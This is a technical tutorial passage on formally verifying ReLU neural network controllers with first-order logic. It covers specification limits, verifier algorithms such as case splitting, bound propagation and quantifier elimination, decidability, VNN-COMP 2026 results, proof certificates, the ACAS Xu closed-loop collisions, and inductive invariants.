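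Grohe and colleagues proved that first-order logic over the reals has no general way to express integrals, even if sentences may multiply variables. Their theorem concerns continuous functions made of finitely many straight pieces, which are the same functions that ReLU networks with one input and one output compute. No sentence with the function symbol F is true of exactly the functions in this class whose integral from 0 to 1 is zero.

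Suppose, for contradiction, that such a sentence φ exists. Let S and T be any two disjoint finite sets of numbers between 0 and 1. Consider a function that is zero except for narrow triangular teeth of equal width and height 1, which point up at each member of S and down at each member of T. Each upward tooth adds as much area as a downward tooth removes, so the integral is zero exactly when S and T have the same number of members.

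A first-order formula can define this function from S and T. If φ existed, replacing F in it with that formula would give a first-order sentence that is true exactly when S and T are the same size. No such sentence exists, so φ cannot exist. Roughly speaking, a sentence has a fixed number of quantifiers, which limits how many objects it can refer to at once, so it can't distinguish two very large sets of equal size from two whose sizes differ by one. Logicians had already proved this for finite ordered structures, and by another known theorem, adding the arithmetic of the real numbers doesn't make such a sentence possible.

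A random number between 0 and 1 is as likely to land on an upward tooth as on a downward one exactly when S and T are the same size. First-order logic therefore also can't express in general that F is as likely to be positive as negative.

The theorem is about a single sentence that works for every network. We can compute the integral for one network, as we just did. In FO(SUM), whose quantifiers range over neurons, we can compute it for all networks of a known depth. With one input and one hidden layer, we add up the areas between the points where the slope may change.

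Ordinary first-order sentences can still do part of the work. The following one is true of the approach controller:

∀d (0 ≤ d ∧ d − F(d) < 0 → d > 134)

If records show that one approach in a thousand starts more than 134 metres away, then at most one first step in a thousand overshoots the obstacle. The 134-metre figure comes from the verifier. A sentence about one step also cannot express requirements about unlimited time, but these can often be established using an inductive invariant, which is a set of states that no step leaves.

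### Words without a definition

A camera image reaches a network as a long list of pixel values. The requirement to brake for pedestrians looks easy to write:

∀x (Pedestrian(x) → F(x) = brake)

Tarski's clauses allow any set of images as the interpretation of Pedestrian, but somebody has to supply the set, and nobody knows a formula over pixel values that defines it. The formula would have to cover images of people in every posture and light, even half hidden behind a parked car, and exclude posters and shop-window dummies. Bollig remarks about pictures of dogs and cats that we would probably not need a neural network if we could write down such a definition.

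No theorem rules out a formula for the images that show a pedestrian, unlike with integrals. A digital camera can produce only finitely many different images, so a list of all those that show a pedestrian would define them, provided people agreed on the borderline cases. But the number of possible grey images of just 100 by 100 pixels with 256 levels of brightness has more than 24,000 digits.

Engineers usually write the specification without a predicate such as "aircraft". They take an image that a person has already labelled and require the network's output to stay correct when the image changes a little. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (Luo and Liu, 2026) does this for networks that locate landmarks on an object, such as points on a parked aircraft. Its sentence requires that, for every blend of one original image with several altered versions of it, the errors in all the landmarks, taken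 together, stay within set limits. The sentence needs no predicate for "aircraft" because a person has already marked the landmarks in the original image. The result therefore applies only to those blends, and a photograph of another aircraft needs a new sentence.

### Using a second network as the definition

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, proposed training another network to stand in for the missing definition. Their example has a network f that drives a car and a "specification network" g that only detects stop signs:

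∀x (g(x) = yes → f(x) = decelerate)

In Tarski's terms, the interpretation of "stop sign" is now the set of images for which g outputs "yes". If both networks use ReLU, the translation into linear arithmetic works for the pair, and Xie and colleagues needed only modest changes to Marabou, an existing verifier. VNN-LIB can now express such a sentence too, because a query may declare two networks and require their inputs to be equal.

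The experiments were much smaller than the example, and none of the networks controlled a vehicle. Xie and colleagues trained traffic-sign classifiers on images of 16 by 16 pixels, along with a separate detector for each of ten kinds of sign. They then checked that whenever the detector for a sign outputs "yes", the classifier names that sign. The verifier proved this in every case. For handwritten digits, it found a counterexample in every case except one, where it ran out of time. Xie and colleagues suspect that the traffic-sign classifiers passed because the images were so coarse. The sign detectors were also tiny, with three hidden layers of five units each.

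Suppose a verifier proved the corresponding sentence for pedestrians. Let P be the set of images that really show a pedestrian, G the set for which g outputs "yes", and B the set for which f brakes. The proof establishes that G lies inside B. To conclude that P lies inside B, we also need P to lie inside G, which means that the detector never misses a pedestrian. That is another universal sentence about the undefined predicate, so no verifier can prove it, although tests on labelled photographs can provide evidence for it.

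If g overlooks people in wheelchairs, for example, the sentence requires nothing of f when someone in a wheelchair is in the road, so it can be true even if the car drives on. False alarms do less harm because they don't hide a danger, though they make the requirement stricter than necessary and can produce counterexamples with no pedestrian in them. A specification network should therefore lean towards "yes", although one that always outputs "yes" would require the car to brake all the time. A network that never outputs "yes" makes the sentence vacuously true, so the vacuity test is needed here as well.

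If developers train f and g on the same photographs, both networks may well miss the same people, and the sentence then leaves out the images where f fails. Xie and colleagues advise training g on different data, preferably with a different architecture, and suggest that regulators or testing bodies such as Germany's TÜV could provide specification networks. This would stop developers from choosing a definition that suits their product, although an official detector can also miss pedestrians.

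Xie and colleagues also used an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, as a specification network to describe which images are realistic. A large reproduction error suggests that the input is unlike the training data. When they restricted a property of digit classifiers to images that the autoencoder reproduced well, the counterexamples they show were much more meaningful, which helps in finding faults. Without the restriction, the counterexamples were often random noise, and none looked close to the original data. In a safety sentence, however, the restriction can exclude a strange but real scene, as the bound of 100 metres can.

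Later work has moved towards making the detector's uncertainty explicit. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) criticises the language of Xie and colleagues, along with Vehicle's, for having no formal treatment of probability. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a research agenda that Neider co-wrote, argue that a perception component should not output just "pedestrian". It should also provide its evidence, an estimate of its uncertainty and the conditions under which it is reliable, and it should be able to output "unknown". With such a detector, we can write a stricter sentence:

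∀x (g(x) ≠ no → f(x) = decelerate)

The car must now brake for doubtful images too. But the sentence still requires nothing when there is a pedestrian in the road and g confidently outputs "no".

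## How a verifier checks a sentence, and when checking is possible

A verifier cannot check infinitely many distances one at a time, so it works on the negated sentence and searches for a counterexample. For the basic safety sentence, that is a distance d with

0 ≤ d, d ≤ 100 and d − F(d) < 0.

To show that the sentence is true, the verifier has to prove that no such distance exists. Failing to find one is not enough, because even a million random tests without a collision leave infinitely many distances untested.

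### The case split, worked through

A ReLU unit is on when its input is positive, and it then outputs that input. Otherwise it is off and outputs 0. Once we fix which units are on, the network is a linear function. The approach controller has two hidden units, so there are four cases.

| h₁ | h₂ | Distances in this case | Next distance | Negative only if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | d ≤ 2 | d | d < 0 |
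| on | off | 2 < d ≤ 100 | 0.5d + 1 | d < −2 |
| on | on | d > 100 | 201 − 1.5d | d > 134 |
| off | on | d ≤ 2 and d > 100 | – | – |

In the first case, a counterexample would need d < 0, but the query requires 0 ≤ d. In the second, it would need 0.5d + 1 < 0, which also requires a negative d. The third case needs d > 100, which the query excludes, and no distance belongs to the fourth. There is no counterexample, so the sentence is true.

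If the query allowed distances up to 140 metres, the third case would have solutions. A verifier would return one of them, perhaps 137 metres, and anyone could confirm the collision by running the controller.

With more inputs, each case is a system of linear inequalities in several variables. Linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, quickly finds a solution or shows that there is none, even for large systems. The difficulty is the number of cases, which can double with every additional unit.

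*DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) defines a verification algorithm as sound if its answers are always correct, and as complete if it terminates on every query. The case split is both sound and complete. Random testing is sound if it reports only counterexamples it has confirmed and otherwise answers "unknown", but it can never establish that a sentence like this one is true.

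### Eliminating quantifiers

An older method doesn't search for anything. It rewrites a formula step by step into an equivalent one without quantifiers. To see what this can do, replace the bound of 100 metres by a variable B:

∀d (0 ≤ d ∧ d ≤ B → d − F(d) ≥ 0)

By the table, a counterexample is a d with 134 < d and d ≤ B. Such a d exists exactly when 134 < B, so the whole formula is equivalent to B ≤ 134, which has no quantifier and gives the exact range of bounds for which the sentence is true.

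This works for all linear conditions. Each condition on d is a lower bound or an upper bound, and a suitable d exists exactly when every lower bound is less than or equal to every upper bound (strictly less if either bound is strict). The procedure removes the innermost quantifier first and works outwards until only comparisons between numbers are left. But ten lower bounds and ten upper bounds produce a hundred new conditions, and the procedure must then remove the next quantifier from those.

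Tarski proved that quantifier elimination also works when formulas may multiply variables. For example, ∃x (x² + bx + c = 0) is equivalent to b² − 4c ≥ 0. His result makes the first-order theory of real arithmetic decidable, meaning that an algorithm can determine whether any given sentence is true in the real numbers. As Bollig notes, Tarski's own procedure was nonelementary, so no fixed tower of exponentials bounds its running time. Later procedures are faster but still take doubly exponential time, and 2 to the power of 2¹⁰ is already a number with 309 digits.

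For linear arithmetic, Bollig proves decidability differently, by closely following the satisfaction clauses. He writes each real number as an infinite string of binary digits and builds automata, machines with finitely many states, that read several such strings in parallel. One automaton checks addition digit by digit with a carry, and another checks which of two numbers is larger. He handles "or" by taking the union of two automata, "not" by taking the complement, and "there is" by erasing one of the strings. The sentence is true exactly when the final automaton accepts some input, which is easy to test.

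### Splitting only when necessary

The first well-known verifier for ReLU networks was Reluplex, a satisfiability solver that Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017. Reluplex gives each ReLU unit one variable for its input and one for its output, and at first largely ignores the connection between them. It uses the simplex method, a linear programming algorithm, to find values that satisfy the linear conditions. If these values give a unit an input of 3 and an output of 5, Reluplex changes one to match the other and continues. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case for a unit only when that unit repeatedly needs correcting.

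Many units never need a split. In the approach controller, d ≤ 100 implies that the input to h₂ is at most 0, so h₂ is always off and two of the four cases disappear. When a combination of on and off choices leads to a contradiction, newer solvers such as NeuralSAT also record the choices that caused it and avoid that combination in the rest of the search.

ACAS Xu, the aircraft benchmark, shows the progress since then. It has 45 networks of 300 neurons each and 186 instances, each of which pairs one network with one property and a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that the original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and that some runs never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools solved all 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds per instance.

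### Bounding the output

The most successful verifiers today rely mainly on bound propagation. They start from a range of inputs and calculate, for each layer in turn, a range guaranteed to contain every value that layer can produce from those inputs.

The simplest version uses intervals. For d between 0 and 100, the input to h₁ lies between −1 and 49, so h₁ lies between 0 and 49, and h₂ is 0. The next distance is d minus a movement of 0 to 49 metres, so interval arithmetic puts it between −49 and 100. This bound is correct but too loose to rule out a collision, because it combines the smallest distance with the largest movement, although the vehicle moves 49 metres only when it starts 100 metres away.

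Bounds are tighter on smaller ranges, so we can cut the range in half and bound each half separately. From 50 to 100 metres, the next distance is at least 50 − 49 = 1, so that half needs no more cuts. From 0 to 50 metres, the lower bound is 0 − 24 = −24, so we cut again. After six cuts there are seven pieces, the lowest from 0 to 1.5625 metres. The lower bound is 0 on that piece and 1 on each of the others, so the basic sentence is true. This procedure is called branch and bound.

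The verifier α,β-CROWN, which Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain for control engineers, uses straight lines instead of fixed intervals. Between 0 and 100 metres, the graph of h₁ never rises above the line that joins its two endpoints, so h₁ ≤ 0.49d. It follows that

d − F(d) ≥ d − 0.49d = 0.51d,

which is at least 0 on the whole range. The line preserves the connection between distance and movement that the intervals lost, and the proof needs no cuts at all.

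Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 stays on or below ReLU(z), so the verifier has to choose α for each lower bound. Suppose we want to prove that the next distance never exceeds 51 metres when the vehicle starts within 100. With α = 0 we get only h₁ ≥ 0, which allows a next distance of up to 100. With α = 1 we get h₁ ≥ 0.5d − 1, so the next distance is at most 0.5d + 1, which is at most 51. A large network requires many such choices, and the verifier improves them by gradient ascent, much as training improves weights. These choices are the α in the name. The β stands for other adjustable numbers that add the conditions "this unit is on" or "this unit is off" to the bounds when the verifier splits on units rather than on the input range.

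The approach controller is unusually easy to verify because its graph only bends upwards. In most networks, positive and negative weights combine bends in both directions, and the gaps between lines and curves accumulate from layer to layer, so verifiers need many splits. α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor, which explains much of its advantage over older solvers.

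Li and colleagues state the problem as proving that a single number stays positive over a box of inputs. Most properties have several conditions, but a few extra neurons at the end of the network can combine them into a condition on the sign of one output. Isac and colleagues use −ReLU(−u) − ReLU(−v), which is at least 0 exactly when u and v both are.

### What is decidable, and at what cost

For ReLU networks and linear conditions, every sentence is decidable, including those that alternate "for all" and "there is". The usual query, whether a counterexample exists, is NP-complete. It is in NP because a short piece of evidence, the on-off pattern of the units, reduces it to one linear program. Bollig presents a proof of NP-hardness that uses very simple networks.

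The proof starts from 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether each letter in a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C" can be made true or false so that every clause is satisfied. We represent true by 1 and false by 0. If a clause has inputs r₁, r₂ and r₃ and contains no "not", the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − r₁ − r₂ − r₃) is 1 when at least one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. If a letter has "not" in front, 1 − r replaces r. The network adds up these values, so the total equals the number of clauses exactly when all of them are satisfied.

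This fails for inputs such as 0.5, so for each input r the proof adds an output ReLU(r − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − r) − 0.5, which is 0 only when r is 0 or 1. The query requires all these outputs to be 0. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every such puzzle, and on the thousands of scheduling and planning problems that reduce to them. This is a worst-case result, and trained networks are often much easier to verify than networks built to encode puzzles. For networks with only linear layers, these queries take polynomial time.

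Conditions that multiply variables remain decidable by Tarski's theorem, as in the polynomial queries that VerSAILLE, a method for proving whole control loops safe, generates. The theorem does not cover smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), because they contain the exponential function. In the 1950s Tarski asked whether real arithmetic is still decidable with exponentiation added. Isac and colleagues proved that this question is equivalent to whether verification is decidable for networks that may use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU, defined as ln(1 + ReLU(x)).

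An algorithm for Tarski's problem would also verify networks that use the sigmoid, tanh or NLReLU, because all three functions can be defined in terms of exponentiation. To prove the converse, Isac and colleagues had to recover exponentiation from the activation functions. For x between 0 and 1, the inverse of the sigmoid is ln x − ln(1 − x), twice the inverse of tanh is ln(1 + x) − ln(1 − x), and NLReLU gives ln(1 + x). Subtracting the second from the first and adding the third leaves ln x. Logarithms can express multiplication, since ln a + ln b = ln(ab), and exponentiation, which is the inverse of the logarithm.

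This direction uses NLReLU, so it doesn't show that verifying networks with only sigmoid and tanh is as hard as Tarski's problem. It might be easier, and it is known to be decidable for networks with a single hidden layer of such units.

Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved in 1996 that the answer to Tarski's question is yes if Schanuel's conjecture is true. Roughly, the conjecture is that the exponential function satisfies no algebraic relations except those that follow from basic laws such as eˣ⁺ʸ = eˣeʸ. Bollig still lists the decidability question as open in his notes of April 2026, which suggests that the conjecture had no accepted proof by then.

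| What sentences may contain | Is truth decidable? | Known cost |
|---|---|---|
| networks without ReLU, simple counterexample queries | yes | polynomial |
| ReLU networks, counterexample queries with linear conditions | yes | NP-complete |
| multiplication of variables, any quantifiers | yes | at most doubly exponential |
| ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU together | open in April 2026 | – |
| exponentials and sines over all real numbers | no | – |

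The last row matters for plants with rotating parts. The sine of πx is 0 exactly when x is a whole number, so sentences with an unrestricted sine can express the arithmetic of whole numbers, which is undecidable by Gödel's work. This argument does not apply when angles stay within a fixed range.

### Deciding up to a tolerance

Engineers routinely verify sigmoid networks by accepting a slightly weaker answer. Sicun Gao, Jeremy Avigad and Edmund Clarke worked out the theory in 2012 under the name δ-decidability. The user picks a small positive number δ and gives every variable a bounded range. The solver then reports either that the query has no solution or that a version with every condition loosened by δ has one. An algorithm can always reach one of these answers, even when the query contains exponentials and sines. The solver dReal is built on this idea.

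The two answers can both be correct for a query close to the borderline. The method avoids the undecidable cases because it only has to be exact away from the borderline. The solver may raise a false alarm about a safe controller, but it never reports "no solution" when a real counterexample exists.

The basic sentence about the approach controller is a borderline case. With δ = 0.01, the loosened query is satisfied by any distance between −0.01 and 100.01 from which the next distance is below 0.01. The distance 0 qualifies, because a vehicle at 0 stays there. The solver may therefore raise a false alarm, and a smaller δ doesn't help. If we only consider vehicles that start at least 0.5 metres away, the loosened range begins at 0.49 metres and no next distance is below 0.49, so the solver must answer that there is no counterexample. A sentence that holds with some margin is therefore much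 easier to verify by this method than one that is only just true.

Bound propagation also works better when a property holds with some margin, because its bounds become accurate but rarely exact. In one of their control examples, Li and colleagues verify that a quantity stays below 0.000001, rather than below 0, because it is exactly 0 at the state the controller is steering towards. Isac and colleagues cite a result that deciding whether a network's largest output reaches 0, up to a permitted error, is NP-complete for both sigmoid and ReLU networks. Allowing this error avoids the open question about decidability, but the problem is still hard in the worst case.

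### How far the tools have come

The annual competition VNN-COMP has compared verifiers since 2020. In its two latest editions, the organisers ran all the tools on rented cloud machines, and each team could choose among several machine types of equal cost. In 2025, eight teams competed on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks, and α,β-CROWN won (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). The 2026 edition was larger, with 13 tools, 553 networks and 3,618 instances, and α,β-CROWN won again. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances on the regular track, or about 94%, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

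The networks ranged from about a hundred parameters to 138 million, but the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The largest was VGGNet16, an image classifier, and in some of its instances only a single pixel changed. Seven tools solved all 62 instances for networks of up to 262,000 parameters that predict the remaining life of aircraft parts. For two classifiers of 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, the best tool solved 160 of 200 instances. It solved only 38 of 60 on a benchmark that Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, had deliberately filled with hard cases.

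The 94% figure is therefore not the chance of success with a new controller. People who propose benchmarks often remove instances that a basic method can solve, which lowers the figure. Participants also vote on which benchmarks belong to the regular track, which may raise it.

In 2026, a correct answer earned 10 points and an incorrect one lost 150. The organisers counted incorrect results together with claimed violations that lacked a valid counterexample.

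| Tool | Instances solved | Incorrect, or counterexample missing |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | none listed |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | none listed |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 |
| Agate | 254 | 955 |

Agate's developer attributes many of its failures to a last-minute bug that damaged the counterexamples in its output files. SobolBox, by contrast, is unsound by design. It samples the network, searches for extreme outputs, and reports that a property is true if none of the extremes it found violates it. On a benchmark with image-generating networks, it gave 19 correct answers and 2 incorrect ones, for a total of −110 points.

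SuperSimple first runs a standard search for counterexamples, then tries bound propagation without splitting, and returns "unknown" if neither succeeds. These two steps decided 92 of the 186 ACAS Xu instances, so roughly half of that benchmark does not need branch and bound.

For most instances, nobody knows the right answer in advance. When two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation must produce a counterexample, or its answer counts as incorrect. But if every tool overlooks the same counterexample, the competition doesn't detect the mistake. Two benchmarks address this. One turns 100 logical puzzles with known answers, half of them solvable, into networks. The other includes instances with counterexamples that the usual search methods are unlikely to find.

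Even a counterexample can be disputed, because most verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, while the software that runs the network rounds its results. Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that met the conditions within a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that one tool could then prove a property and another "refute" it, with both correct under the rules. In 2026, a counterexample had to satisfy the original conditions exactly to count against another tool's proof. One that missed an output condition by at most 0.0001 still earned points but could not overturn a proof.

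### Proof certificates

A false claim of safety is the most dangerous error a verifier can make and the hardest to notice. Anyone can test a counterexample by running the network, but the claim that no counterexample exists depends on the verifier's own code. This concern is more pressing for Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition, because its developers at Stony Brook University produced it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Vibecheck had no incorrect results in the competition, but that is evidence from testing, which verification is meant to improve on.

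The remedy is for the verifier to output a proof that a much simpler program can check. For linear inequalities, such proofs are short. By a theorem called Farkas' lemma, whenever a system of linear inequalities has no solution, one can multiply the inequalities by suitable numbers and add them up to get an obvious contradiction. Here is a complete certificate for the basic safety sentence:

| Case (h₁, h₂) | Take | Multiply by | Combine with | Contradiction |
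|---|---|---|---|---|
| off, off | d ≥ 0 | 1 | d < 0 | 0 < 0 |
| on, off | d ≥ 0 | 0.5 | 0.5d + 1 < 0 | 1 < 0 |
| on, on | d ≤ 100 | 2 | 2d > 200 | 200 < 200 |
| off, on | 0.5d ≤ 1 | 4 | 2d > 200 | 200 < 4 |

The checking program has to confirm that the four cases cover every possibility, that the inequalities come from the network and the query, and that the sums are right. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the numbers 1, 0.5, 2 and 4. A bug in the search can no longer lead to a false claim of safety, because it can at most produce a certificate that fails the check.

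Certificates for large networks can be enormous, since a search that ends with a million cases needs a contradiction for each. Complexity theory suggests that better tools cannot always avoid this. Deciding whether a universal sentence about a ReLU network is true is coNP-complete, so unless NP and coNP are equal, which most theorists doubt, some true sentences have no short proofs in any format. A false sentence can always be refuted with a short counterexample.

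VNN-COMP doesn't yet require certificates. Ladner and colleagues describe them as a longer-term goal, and several groups, including NeuralSAT's developers, have published methods for producing them. Until verifiers routinely provide certificates, a cautious engineer can run two different verifiers on the same query. However, both may compute their bounds with the same library, as α,β-CROWN and SuperSimple do.

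## From single decisions to behaviour over time

ACAS Xu, the aircraft benchmark from earlier sections, is meant for unmanned aircraft. Its designers computed a large table with the best advisory for each situation, and engineers then trained neural networks to reproduce the table in a thousandth of the space. There are 45 networks, each with 6 layers of 50 ReLU units. The system switches between them according to its previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values).

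Verifiers can now settle every question in the benchmark, including those about Property 3, which requires the controller to advise a turn when the other aircraft is dead ahead and closing in. Property 3 is an open-loop property, meaning that it concerns single decisions of the controller, without the plant. But a turn doesn't prevent a collision if the aircraft turns too slowly, or if the next advisory, a second later, turns it back. Avoiding collisions is a closed-loop property, which concerns how the controller and the plant act on each other over time.

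### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove that the whole loop is safe. They assumed, in the system's favour, that the other aircraft (the intruder) flies straight at constant speed, that the sensors are perfect, and that the system's own aircraft follows every advisory exactly and at once. An encounter begins with the two aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's range. It ends in a near mid-air collision ("collision" below) if they come within 500 feet of each other with no vertical separation left.

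Bak and Tran worked backwards from collisions. They divided all possible collision states into 1,267,200 parts, the product of 4 divisions for relative position, 11 for the aircraft's own speed, 12 for the intruder's speed, 240 for heading, 5 for the previous advisory and 2 for whether the vertical separation is changing. For each part, they calculated the states one second earlier that could lead to it, kept those in which the network gives the advisory needed to get there, then went back another second. If the backward search reaches a state outside the system's range, an ordinary encounter can end in that collision.

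They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the network, so that a finite number of runs covered every case. A collision in this rounded version might not occur in the original, so they replayed each collision they found on the original networks with unrounded inputs.

Bak and Tran found real collisions, usually in less than a minute. In one, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path, and the system turned it back into that path. In another encounter, which lasted 159 seconds, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, when the relative angle jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. These angles are the same direction, but as network inputs they are as far apart as possible. Bak and Tran consider the jump a strong candidate for the cause.

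Many of the failures involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran next restricted the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. They proved the rounded version safe in this range, which took 3.7 million cases and about 32 minutes. The proof would apply to an aircraft that actually rounded its inputs in this way, but it does not cover the original networks. It also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft flying head-on, each at 1,200 feet per second, would cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in less than half a second, so they could pass through it between two checks. Bak and Tran note that existing methods could extend the analysis to continuous time. At own speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they again found a collision when using the original networks.

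Simulation would have missed most of this. An earlier evaluation of the networks had simulated 1.5 million encounters. Bak and Tran ran a hundred batches of that size, with random starting states and the same ideal assumptions as in their proof. A batch contained 17.07 collisions on average when both aircraft were at the same altitude, but only 0.07, or about seven in 150 million encounters, when their vertical separation changed. The simulated collisions were also less varied. At the same altitude, none had an own speed above 452.3 feet per second, whereas the backward search found a collision at 881.6.

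These collisions show that a controller can pass many open-loop checks and still steer an aircraft into a collision that the controller could have avoided by doing nothing. They are not evidence about the system that aircraft carry, because the networks come from an early prototype.

### Unrolling a fixed number of steps

A first-order sentence can cover several steps by applying the function symbol step repeatedly. For three steps of the approach controller, we can write

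∀d (2 ≤ d ∧ d ≤ 100 → step(d) > 0 ∧ step(step(d)) > 0 ∧ step(step(step(d))) > 0).

To check it, a verifier joins three copies of the network, with the plant's rule between them. This is called unrolling.

Errors in the bounds can grow quickly from one copy to the next. From a distance of 2 to 100 metres, the vehicle moves 0 to 49 metres in one step, so interval arithmetic gives a next distance between −47 and 100 metres. A second step reduces the lower bound to −96 and a third to −145, although the vehicle never comes closer than 2 metres.

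*Closing the Loop* presents CLIPPER, a tool that reduces this problem. CLIPPER can carry linear bounds, expressed in terms of the starting state, through all the steps, which preserves the connection between distance and movement. It can also split the range of possible states in the middle of a run as well as at the start. With the same number of splits, this made the final sets of states 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller in two test problems. The tests covered twelve standard problems with horizons of 10 to 50 steps. The specification holds in eight of them, and CLIPPER proved it in six of those, but not in the two that concern a quadrotor and a docking spacecraft.

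Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) point out in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* that guarantees of this kind usually cover only seconds. A cruise control system must stay safe for the whole trip, however long it is.

### Why "never" is hard to express

To express "the vehicle never hits the obstacle", we could try to define the set of all distances it visits. From 100 metres, the approach controller takes the vehicle to 51, 26.5, 14.25, 8.125 and so on. After n steps the distance is 2 + 98/2ⁿ. These distances form an infinite set of separate points that approach 2 without reaching it.

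No formula of real arithmetic defines this set. By Tarski's quantifier elimination, every formula with one free variable is equivalent to a combination of polynomial equations and inequalities in that variable. A polynomial that is not zero everywhere has finitely many roots, and its sign is constant between them. Every such formula therefore defines a finite union of points and intervals. The set here consists of infinitely many separate points, so it is not such a union. Allowing the symbol F doesn't change this, because the earlier formula Net already defines F in real arithmetic.

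Adding exponentiation doesn't help either. It lets us write the curve 2 + 98/2ᵗ, but we still can't restrict t to whole numbers, because the definable sets of real numbers are again finite unions of points and intervals. Logicians call structures with this property o-minimal. In our example, any definable set that contains the whole path must also contain an unbroken interval just above 2 metres, most of which the vehicle never visits. *O-Minimal Invariants for Discrete-Time Dynamical Systems* (2018) proves a related result for linear systems with any number of variables, where the set must contain a whole "trajectory cone". *Invariants for Continuous Linear Dynamical Systems* (2020) also uses o-minimality to study which sets can contain the path of a system.

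No one sentence can express safety at all times for all controllers, even if it avoids defining the path, though such a sentence may well exist for a single controller. The reason comes from computability theory. A piecewise affine map is a function made of finitely many linear pieces, each with a constant added. The reachability problem asks whether repeatedly applying such a map to a starting point ever produces a given target point. Koiran, Cosnard and Garzon proved in 1994 that no algorithm can decide this for all such maps of the plane, as Ghahremani, Kelmendi and Ouaknine (2023) recount in *Reachability in Injective Piecewise Affine Maps*.

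This is because such maps can imitate any computer. A Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, reads and writes symbols on a long tape. We can store the tape in two numbers, one whose digits are the symbols to the left of the machine's current position and one whose digits are those to the right. When the machine moves one place, a digit passes from one number to the other. This only requires multiplying or dividing by a fixed number and adding or subtracting a digit, so each instruction becomes a linear piece of the map. The map then reaches a certain point exactly when the machine halts, and Alan Turing proved that whether a machine ever halts is undecidable.

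No single first-order sentence, with a function symbol for the map and constants for the two points, is true exactly when the map reaches the target. If there were one, we could replace the function symbol with a formula for any given map, as we did with Net, and use Tarski's procedure to decide whether the result is true. That would solve the reachability problem, which is undecidable. With a limit on the number of steps, the problem becomes decidable, as *On The Complexity of Bounded Time and Precision Reachability* (2016) explains, because the steps can then be unrolled.

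Piecewise affine maps may jump from one piece to the next, whereas ReLU networks are always continuous, but continuity doesn't seem to help much. *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable* (Löfberg, 2026) reviews results about stability, which means that runs starting close enough to a given point stay near it and every run eventually settles there. Stability is undecidable for continuous piecewise affine maps in three dimensions, and Milan Korda's work extends this result to linear plants with ReLU controllers. Stability differs from reachability, but both concern unlimited time.

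Reachability can still be easy to decide for individual systems. For piecewise maps of the line, Ghahremani and colleagues describe its decidability as a longstanding open question, even with only two pieces. But they also give a simple procedure for maps whose paths never return to a piece after leaving it, and the approach controller is one of these. For example, a vehicle that starts at 100 metres never stands exactly 3 metres from the obstacle, because that would require 98/2ⁿ = 1, and 98 is not a power of 2. Its distance goes from about 3.53 metres to 2.77 in one step.

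### Inductive invariants

We don't need to know exactly which states a system visits if we can find a larger set that contains them all and is still safe. An inductive invariant is a set of states that contains the starting states and that no step of the system leaves. If Inv(x) is a formula for such a set, three universal sentences establish safety for unlimited time:

1. ∀x (Start(x) → Inv(x))
2. ∀x (Inv(x) → Inv(step(x)))
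3. ∀x (Inv(x) → ¬Unsafe(x))

The first sentence implies that the system starts inside the set. The second implies that if the system is inside the set after n steps, it is also inside after n + 1, so by induction it is inside after any number of steps. Together with the third sentence, this implies that the system is never in an unsafe state. None of the three sentences mentions time or covers more than one step. The induction takes place outside the structure, in ordinary mathematics.

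Suppose the approach controller always takes over between 50 and 100 metres from the obstacle, and let Inv(d) be 2 ≤ d ∧ d ≤ 100. The first sentence is true because 50 to 100 lies within 2 to 100. The second is true because, for d between 2 and 100, the next distance is 0.5d + 1, which rises from 2 at d = 2 to 51 at d = 100 and so stays between 2 and 100. The third is true because Unsafe holds only at distances of 0 or less. The vehicle therefore never comes closer than 2 metres to the obstacle, however long it runs. For a network too large to check by hand, a verifier would search for a d between 2 and 100 whose next distance is below 2 or above 100.

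A property can be true at every step of every run and still not be an inductive invariant. If the vehicle starts from at most 100 metres, d > 0 always holds. But d > 0 also holds at 140 metres, from which the next distance is −9, so the second sentence is false when Inv is d > 0. The verifier's counterexample is a state that never occurs in these runs. To exclude it, we have to add an upper bound to the formula, even though the requirement concerns only the lower bound. The largest invariant that avoids the obstacle is 0 < d ∧ d < 134.

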